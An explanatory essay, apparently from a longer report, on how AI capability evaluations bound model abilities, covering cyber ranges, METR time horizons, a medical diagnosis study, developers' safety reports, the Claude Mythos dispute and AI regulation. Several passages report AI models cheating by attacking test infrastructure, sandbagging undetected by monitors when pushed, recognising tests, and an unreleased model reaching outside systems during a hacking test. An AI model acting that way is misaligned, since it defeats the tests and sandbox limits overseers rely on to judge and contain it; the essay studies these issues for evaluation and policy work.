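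Irregular's results show that a saturated test can hide a large difference between models. On its simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%, which made them look nearly equal. But on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

A test can just as easily make an improvement look larger than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% on Zero Energy and its successor scored 100%, but a moderate improvement in ability could have caused that jump. This is likely when an attack is long, because the model has to complete every stage. If an attack has 50 stages and the model completes each one 90% of the time, it succeeds in 0.5% of runs. Raising the rate per stage to 99.9% raises overall success to 95%. Neither the 6-point gap nor the 100-point gap measures how much better the new model is.

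Zero Energy is now saturated too, at least in the form AISI used. The two Astra models still differ in the time and cost of each success, however. GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much. AISI could also make the range harder by adding the missing defenders, which would correct its largest bias.

### METR's human baselines

METR's time horizon was partly a response to saturation, which occurs when models approach the maximum score on a fixed set of questions. Its scale is based on how long tasks take people, so it can be extended as long as testers can find longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* found that readers often misinterpreted the time horizon chart because its measures are complicated.

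The scale depends on the people METR times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper on the method, reports that METR timed experts in the relevant field. An expert in a field may not know a particular project. Suppose a task takes one hour for a programmer who maintains the software and four hours for an equally skilled newcomer. A model that completes half of such tasks has a horizon of one hour by the maintainer's time and four hours by the newcomer's. The longer figure would mislead a company that wants to know how the model compares with its own experienced staff.

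People who give up bias the results in the other direction. If half the people who try a task give up, and testers average only the times of those who finish, the task looks shorter than it really is for a typical expert. Testers then underestimate the horizon of a model that completes it. People probably give up more often on long tasks, so this bias could distort the doubling time too.

Timing people on long tasks also takes a lot of labor, because a 27-hour task takes one person more than three working days and a reliable estimate needs several people. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. But if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in a year. METR would then need tasks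 that take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, and few tasks that long have an answer that a program can check.

Task length and scoring difficulty therefore make the same problem worse. METR can use only checkable tasks, which may overstate the models' abilities, or include open-ended ones, which require human judges who may disagree. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed. For now, a single time horizon describes checkable work much better than research as a whole.

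OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3 because it used actions more efficiently than a human baseline on 96% of the levels. The model clearly beat the baseline, but whether it matched people in general depends on which people set the baseline and how hard they tried to use few actions.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Medicine offers a clearer case because one study measured how much an additional aid helped its human comparison group. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a scaffold in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. It diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. Revell (2026) specifies the comparison group in the headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist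 doctors in complex diagnoses*.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The AI or the physician reads a two- or three-sentence summary of a case, then asks questions and orders tests. Another AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the real patient never had a requested test, this model invents a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't reveal a wrong line of inquiry. This is much closer to medical practice than a multiple-choice question, which would give the test-taker the evidence upfront.

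The 21 physicians in that version, 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, worked in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. They worked alone and could not use search engines, AI models or other online medical sources, because a search might have found the published cases and their answers. They got 19.9% of the diagnoses right on average, and the best of them got 41%. MAI-DxO got about 80% right at a similar cost in medical tests.

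The rule against looking things up was a sensible protection against leaks, but it denied doctors an aid they have at work. Park (2026), in the Korean article *Better than a doctor*, reports that in the 2026 version, generalists without references diagnosed 22% of the cases, while those with textbooks and internet search diagnosed 36%.

| Cases | Physicians' aids | MAI-DxO | Physicians | AI's lead |
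|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | None | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Very hard | Textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| Emergency department | | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

Letting physicians use references cut the AI's lead by 14 points, or almost a quarter. A headline that the AI is nearly four times as accurate as doctors would apply only to doctors without references. With references, the ratio is 2.3. The smaller lead might still be too large or too small. If any physicians found the published case online, their 36% score with references overstates how well they would do on a new patient, and the AI's lead on new patients would be larger.

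Comparing the AI with generalists increases its lead, but nobody measured by how much. Park cites *TechCrunch*'s objection that specialists or teams handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. The generalists' 36% is therefore at best a loose lower bound on what a hospital could do. Nori and colleagues also ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole teams. The journal can publish a correct diagnosis only because somebody eventually established it, so the patients' own doctors, with enough time and tests, must often have succeeded where the generalists in the study failed.

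The simulated panel explains little of the AI's lead in accuracy, so comparing it with one physician is less unfair than it might seem. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without the panel and 81.9% with it. The panel mainly helped by cutting the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

Other features of the 2025 version make the AI's lead look too small. The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's headline score covered all 304. The AI tended to do better on those 56. The automated judge sometimes marked correct answers wrong, though it disagreed with human graders on only five of 112 diagnoses. Most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory can't explain the AI's high score on them. o3 dates from 2025, so a system built on a current model would probably do better.

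The physicians may not have been at their best either. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and the physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A physician treating a real patient with a puzzling illness would come back to the case over several days.

Although the biases have opposite signs, the study gives good evidence that MAI-DxO is far more accurate on hard published cases than a generalist working alone, even one with textbooks and a search engine. Neither the physicians' lack of references in the first version nor the panel explains a lead of 47 points. To show that MAI-DxO is better than a hospital's specialists, the study would need an upper bound on how well the specialists would do, and it provides none.

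The hard cases also contain no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people, just as a test using only faulty functions can't measure false alarms in sound code. The AI's lead is smaller on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients, including some with nothing seriously wrong.

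## How developers and their critics use the bounds

A developer describes the same model to two audiences. It shows customers the best scores it can get, because they want to know how much the model can do. In a safety report, it has to show that the model's dangerous abilities stay below a threshold, or that its safeguards against them are adequate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, addresses both audiences in its first two sentences. OpenAI introduces Astra as the most capable model it has broadly deployed, and then as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

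Developers have a reason to test a model's abilities more thoroughly for customers than for safety assessments. Poor elicitation reduces sales when customers read the score, but it may spare the developer some expensive safeguards when the score measures a danger. However, clear public cases of a company putting more effort into impressing buyers than into testing the safety of the same ability are hard to find.

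The Astra card shows that OpenAI put different amounts of effort into testing different dangers. In its main hacking tests, the model ran at the highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that share the work), and OpenAI concluded that it was over the threshold. In one test of whether Astra could improve AI systems, OpenAI cut the usual time limit from ten hours to five, and it concluded that this ability was below the threshold. The shorter limit may have lowered the score, but it also made the test cheaper, and the two results concern different abilities, so they are not good evidence of a double standard.

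### The case against safety reports

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is a 2025 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices. Stein-Perlman argues that companies usually don't explain where the danger threshold is, and that they elicit too little of a model's ability for its score to be the upper bound a safety claim needs.

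| Model and danger | What the company reported | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, biology | Strong results on all four tests, matching or beating experts on three | Why these results didn't show a dangerous ability |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, biology | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Any comparison with people |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, biology | Scores below "thresholds of concern" | What most of the thresholds meant, and which tests decided the matter |
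| OpenAI's Deep Research, hacking | 70% on professional-level challenges, without internet access | What score would indicate danger |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, hacking | "Generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7 on three cyber ranges | The scores |

Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of those three ranges, so Opus 4 must have done well on them, yet Anthropic said it had ruled out a dangerous hacking ability. Anthropic had also written of Sonnet 3.7 that one biology test was saturated and could no longer rule out danger, but it didn't mention this when it reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same test. It also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it had released under stricter safeguards, but a model that is weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

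Several of Stein-Perlman's examples of poor elicitation concern AI research tasks. Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of RE-Bench in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's, though Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic counted only one attempt at such tasks, although Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. When Google DeepMind rescored its only AI research test to allow several attempts, the result rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman also cites the jump from 5% to 100% on Meta's hacking tests, described in the section on scaffolds. The models did not have dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta had been wrong to think that its tests showed this.

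The complaint about thresholds is the stronger of the two. If a company doesn't say what score would worry it, nobody can check its conclusion, whether or not the model is dangerous. The elicitation examples show that companies sometimes greatly underestimate their models, but not how often this happens. Stein-Perlman calls them cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis.

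A strong score doesn't prove danger either. One commenter on the post defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require the long-term memory and continuous learning that real work does. The later trial, in which o3 and similar models gave laboratory novices no clear benefit, partly supports this. OpenAI may therefore have been right about o3, but it did not make this argument in its report. The commenter also couldn't see how the same reasoning would justify treating Opus 4 as dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

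### The 2026 reports

OpenAI's 2026 reports answer much of the complaint about thresholds. The Astra card gives a threshold for each of its main biology tests and explains where it came from. Four of the tests cover the practical laboratory knowledge a novice would need to make a known biological weapon, which is how OpenAI defines "High" capability. The thresholds come from experts' scores on the same questions.

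| Test | Threshold | Score if refusals count as wrong | Score if refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI calls the last column a "conservative upper bound". As with the missing survey answers in the first section, the score Astra would have got if it had answered every question lies somewhere between the two columns. The test of unwritten know-how has 60 questions, and the percentages fit 38 right answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have reached the threshold by getting 10 of those 16 right. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra's biology skills separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give Astra 86% on this test.

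The last column is an upper bound only with respect to refusals, because a better prompt or scaffold might also correct some wrong answers. OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that its evaluations are "a lower bound on potential capabilities". This hardly affects the "High" rating, which OpenAI gave Astra as a precaution because it may have passed three of the four thresholds.

Whether the scores are lower bounds matters more for the next level, "Critical." A model is Critical in biology if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or could do all the work without human help. OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction, and Astra scored below the threshold on each. For example, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on a test with harmless viral shells, and at most 0.45 against 0.75 on one about how coronaviruses enter cells. OpenAI concluded that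 it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical. But if the scores are lower bounds, Astra's full ability could be above the thresholds.

OpenAI has some better arguments. It ran a version of Astra that it had not trained to refuse, which removes one cause of underestimation. It points out that one test, on the effects of changes to a protein, is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score suggests that the model would struggle with the harder task too. The large shortfall on the coronavirus test is more reassuring than the small one on viral shells. However, OpenAI says that the thresholds for the three newest tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. The results are reasonable evidence that Astra falls short of Critical, but they don't put an upper bound on what a well-funded laboratory could get from it.

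A test that OpenAI is retiring shows that a low score can be misleading. The model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the scores probably reflect how the models answered more than what they knew. OpenAI had not told them that only one protein was right, and a model that named several may have received no credit. Some earlier model versions inferred that there was one right answer from an accidental hint, a label in the test's software that included "single_true".

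The card is less open about AI research. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High but doesn't give the threshold in its discussion of the test. With so few bugs, the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 88%. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separated the evaluations that decide each rating from "additional informational assessments". This addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that readers couldn't tell which tests mattered.

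Sandbagging could still undermine the results. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, though this doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries about sandbagging in its successor, which showed more signs of recognising tests and did slightly worse on the High-level biology tests. He thinks the new models probably don't deserve a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't confident. The drop alone is weak evidence of sandbagging, since more cautious refusals or chance could also explain it.

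### From inability to safeguards

As models pass more capability thresholds, their developers have to rely less on the models' inability to cause harm and more on safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for three stages. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release.

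These protections require an upper bound on the harm that gets past the safeguards, not on what the model can do. A run of tests without failures has the same weaknesses here as in a test of ability. OpenAI built a test in which a model faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

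Stein-Perlman also complained that nobody holds companies to account for running and interpreting their tests well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It only partly addresses the complaint, because the assessors still work under an arrangement with OpenAI.

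### Precautionary classification

A company that can't show that a model is below a capability threshold can treat it as if it were above. This precautionary classification means the company adds protections without waiting for proof that the model has the capability.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against biological weapons. OpenAI set out similar preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that by December the company was assuming its new models could pose a "high" risk.

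The policy makes sense when the evidence is ambiguous and a mistake could be disastrous. On the test of unwritten know-how, Astra's score without refusals was between 63% and 90%, and the threshold was 80%. OpenAI added safeguards without first having to find out which side of the threshold the model was on.

But precaution also makes Astra less useful to legitimate users. Defenders use proof-of-concept exploits to check that a flaw is real. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed only 2.4% of requests to build one, compared with 92% for organisations in Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders. Security teams outside the programme therefore can't use Astra for most of this work.

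A precautionary rating also provides little information about the model, so neither critics nor the developer can cite it as proof of the model's danger or skill. A company that rates a model High still needs an upper bound below the Critical threshold to rule out a Critical rating.

### The "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets different requirements for High and Critical models. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

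A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all of Astra's agentic work for dangerous actions. On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold. That claim required a lower bound at or above the threshold, whereas the August statement required only that nobody had found an upper bound below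 it.

The main evidence came from supervised tests on real software. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to break out of its protections after 29 hours. OpenAI's experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the security features that ordinary users have, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

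Astra made the second browser attack without an advantage that could have explained the success of the first. The experts could supervise Astra but not give it ideas, so a skilled attacker working with the model might do better than it did in these tests. The successes are therefore solid evidence of what Astra can do to these two targets.

They are weaker evidence that it can do the same to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of targets it tried. Irregular tested Astra separately and reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The first condition therefore seems plausible but unproven.

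The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test in December bears on the second condition. Given only a goal, the Astra models attacked a hardened network from start to finish. Turning off the safeguards was appropriate because the rating concerns what a model can do with the right access. But the network had no active defenders, so the test supports the rating but doesn't establish how Astra would do against a well-defended company. OpenAI still had good reason to apply the Critical safeguards, because it clearly could not rule out that level.

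OpenAI also checked Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI concluded that memory might have inflated the score, so it built the version with newer flaws described in the previous section. Astra took over the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws.

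The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and to limit the model's advanced hacking abilities at first to a small group of testers. It was not the only cause of the delay. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned training run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a hacking test. Still, Stein-Perlman had not expected test results to affect companies' training and release decisions much, but in this case they did.

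### The dispute over Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in the ability to find and exploit security flaws. It withheld the model from general release and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software that included up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

Sceptics called this exaggerated. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many benchmarks and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Others cited AISLE's finding that small models could recognise some of the same flaws when given the relevant code. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used software library for transferring data, said that nothing Mythos had found showed it was better than earlier tools.

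Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated the two abilities separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

The two intervals overlap, so the index alone doesn't prove that Mythos led GPT-5.5 by much. Direct comparisons strengthen the case. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can take control of a program through a known flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited this way. If the figure is 65%, Mythos succeeded on about 27% of the possible tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks.

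Epoch AI also found two reasons why informed people had disagreed about GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing members received. Many early comparisons also relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. Sceptics who reported similar results for the two models were often accurate, but those results couldn't be used to measure the gap between them.

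The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times as high, in May. But Project Glasswing also increased spending on the search. If the organisations also put 3.6 times as much effort into searching in May, they found no more flaws per unit of effort than before. Nobody has published the amount of effort, so the rise could come from a better model, a larger search, or both.

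Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, tried to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, using security fixes in the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025, about 65 a month in February and March with a new scaffold and Opus 4.6, and 423 in April with Mythos. Wiblin concludes that the scaffold and the model each made a large difference. That is reasonable, but the monthly totals also depend on how many people and how much computing power the developers used.

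The curl result points the other way. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world. Epoch AI suggests that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos could have found. This may be true, but several of those tools had searched the code before Mythos did and had probably removed the easier flaws. The flaw Mythos found could also have been the only one left or one of fifty, so the result doesn't show what share of the remaining flaws it found.

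Reports from other organisations were more favourable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although Mythos found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's main advantages in searching for flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These advantages could still save defenders a lot of work.

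| Claim | What it needed | What its supporters had |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos is a leap in exploiting flaws | A score for Mythos far above older models' scores under the same conditions | This, on several benchmarks |
| Mythos is a leap in finding flaws | The same, with equal spending | A high lower bound for Mythos, but no upper bound for older models |
| Older or smaller models can match Mythos | A lower bound for them at or above an upper bound for Mythos | Scores from small models that had extra help, and ties on nearly saturated tests |
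| Nobody has proved a leap in finding flaws | Only that the evidence leaves the question open | This, as of June |

The sceptics were therefore right to doubt half of Anthropic's claim, but their evidence didn't show it was false. To settle the question, a tester would have to give Mythos and an older model the same code, scaffold, budget and staff, and count the real flaws each found.

Wiblin argues that how far one model leads another matters less than both sides assumed, because what society needs to do about AI hacking depends on what models can do in absolute terms. It would be more worrying if older models could already find most of the same flaws, because more people could already use those models. A lower bound on what any widely available model can do is enough for this argument. The lack of visible disasters is only weak evidence against the argument, because safeguards may be working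 and some break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

Wiblin also withdrew a claim made in April that Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth. That would require a high success rate against nearly all computers, including well-protected phones, and Anthropic had published no such result. Finding serious flaws in every major operating system doesn't show that a model can combine them into a complete break-in.

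### Who gains from each bound

Each of these groups has something to gain from a particular result.

| Group | If the model proves capable | If the model proves incapable |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | Gains prestige and customers, but may face delays and restrictions | Can release it with fewer safeguards, but looks weaker |
| Rival developers | Lose customers, unless they can show that their own models are as good | Gain customers |
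| Security vendors | Can sell protection against it | Can sell tools that make up for its weaknesses |
| Sceptics | Lose credibility | Gain credibility |
| Safety advocates | Gain support for stricter rules | Find it harder to argue that the danger is urgent |

A developer's interests can conflict within a single announcement. Saying that a model may be too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities. Anthropic drew worldwide attention to Mythos but gave up the income from selling it widely. In August, OpenAI told the public how capable its next model was, but also committed to restrictions on it. Giving up income or accepting restrictions makes such statements somewhat more credible than ordinary advertising, but doesn't prove them, since a company might think the publicity was worth a few weeks' delay.

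A developer benefits from showing that it has caught up with a rival. Wiblin noticed that OpenAI did not claim that GPT-5.5 was finding large numbers of serious new flaws, as Anthropic had claimed of its own model. OpenAI had a commercial reason to make that claim if it could, so Wiblin guessed that GPT-5.5 was less capable than Anthropic's model. But Wiblin acknowledges that OpenAI may not have looked for such flaws.

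Security companies have interests on both sides. AISLE and Semgrep gain if models need the software they sell. The Glasswing members that praised Mythos had access that their competitors lacked, and Wiblin suggests that they may have wanted to stay on good terms with Anthropic. They had also seen evidence that outsiders had not, so their opinions are still worth something.

Safety advocates can also reward developers for the wrong thing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a ranking by a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. It put OpenAI first in risk assessment for its broader set of evaluations and varied work with outside testers, and it gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. More evaluations are generally better, but a company can run dozens and still have no upper bound on what its model can do if each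 one elicits too little from the model. A ranking should therefore also consider how much each test can rule out.

Having an interest in a claim is a reason for others to check it, but doesn't make it false. If a developer would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had one, the announcement should not change anyone's mind, but a test that outsiders can repeat still should. FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of the bugs that Fort's scanner found, so those bugs were real regardless of what AISLE sells. Anthropic also published digital fingerprints of its descriptions of some undisclosed flaws that it said Mythos had found. Once it releases the descriptions, anyone can verify that it wrote them before making the claim.

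## What regulators and government testers ask for

A law can change what a developer gains from a test result. It can require the developer to show that a model's risk is below some level, which requires an upper bound. It can require the developer only to report what the tests found. Or it can let the government intervene once someone has demonstrated a danger, which requires a lower bound. The European rules come closest to requiring an upper bound, while American state laws mostly require reports. The bills before Congress mix these approaches.

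### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers most companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to comply. METR (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies. Enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include the power to request access to a model and to recall it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

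Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its large-scale risks are acceptable. These risks always include mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each of these four, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment, and the Code gives under-elicitation as an example. The margin must also allow for later improvements in the model's abilities and for attackers getting around the safeguards.

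The Code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to reduce the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Developers must also match the elicitation skills of the attackers in each risk scenario, and the tools and scaffolds that the model will probably have in use. Clymer defends this kind of upper bound, which is relative to a named adversary.

Before selling the model, the developer must send the European AI Office a report that justifies its conclusion and describes the safety margin. The report must include every relevant test result, a description of how the developer elicited it, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. It must also identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

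The Code therefore requires an upper bound on the risk that remains after safeguards, rather than on the model's abilities. A developer could comply while selling a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra if its safeguards were strong enough. But developers propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Code sets no minimum for the width of the margin. How strict the requirement is in practice depends largely on how often the AI Office rejects weak justifications.

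Two exemptions also reward low scores, which gives developers a reason to elicit little from their own models. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks. The Code's security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, so a developer also has a reason to get the highest possible score from the downloadable model. Developers claiming the evaluation exemption must allow a wide margin for measurement error, but the Code mentions no margin for the security exemption.

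### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer and sets no minimum level of elicitation. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

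SB 53 thus requires developers to report what they found. A company that tested for one afternoon and found nothing can report that, unless its framework committed it to more testing. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. After a weak test, a company could truthfully say "our tests did not find this ability", but saying "the model lacks this ability" might be misleading.

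A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it breaks a promise in its own framework. The fines make these promises enforceable but discourage precise ones, because a regulator can much more easily show that a company broke a promise to run 299 attempts at each task than a promise to test "appropriately". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

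SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. They don't have to report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so they can test for this behavior without creating a reportable incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the governor has signed the final version. Its text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) closely follows SB 53, but requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how developers handle each subject. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. A new state office may add reporting requirements, so New York could probably make developers disclose how much effort they put into elicitation without passing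 another law.

Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. As METR explains, the auditors will check whether a developer followed the required procedures, but the law doesn't direct them to judge whether its models are safe. A developer could pass by running the tests it had promised, even if those tests would never have detected a dangerous ability.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. None is law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

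| Bill | Who tests | What a developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Enough to win approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | That the model meets federal safety standards |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard |

MONITOR puts the burden most clearly on the developer, because a model cannot go on the market without approval. Whether this amounts to requiring an upper bound depends on the evidence the regulator accepts. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House has separately given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

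The SAFE bill combines two standards of evidence. Models would have to meet safety standards before a company deployed them, even internally. The government would also have emergency powers, but only over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). This wording suggests that officials would need evidence of danger to use those powers. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Until then, the bill would mainly let the government act on demonstrated danger.

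SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Enforcing such a limit requires a test whose bias stays constant from one model to the next. A developer close to the limit would benefit from eliciting its old model's capabilities thoroughly and its new model's poorly. If the old model already scored near the test's maximum, even a large improvement would look like slow growth.

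FRONTIER has changed since its sponsors introduced it in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill, which included independent audits and duties that varied with the developer's size. Of the three current bills, FRONTIER requires the least of a developer whose tests have found nothing.

A draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, is an example of a rule based on demonstrated danger. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

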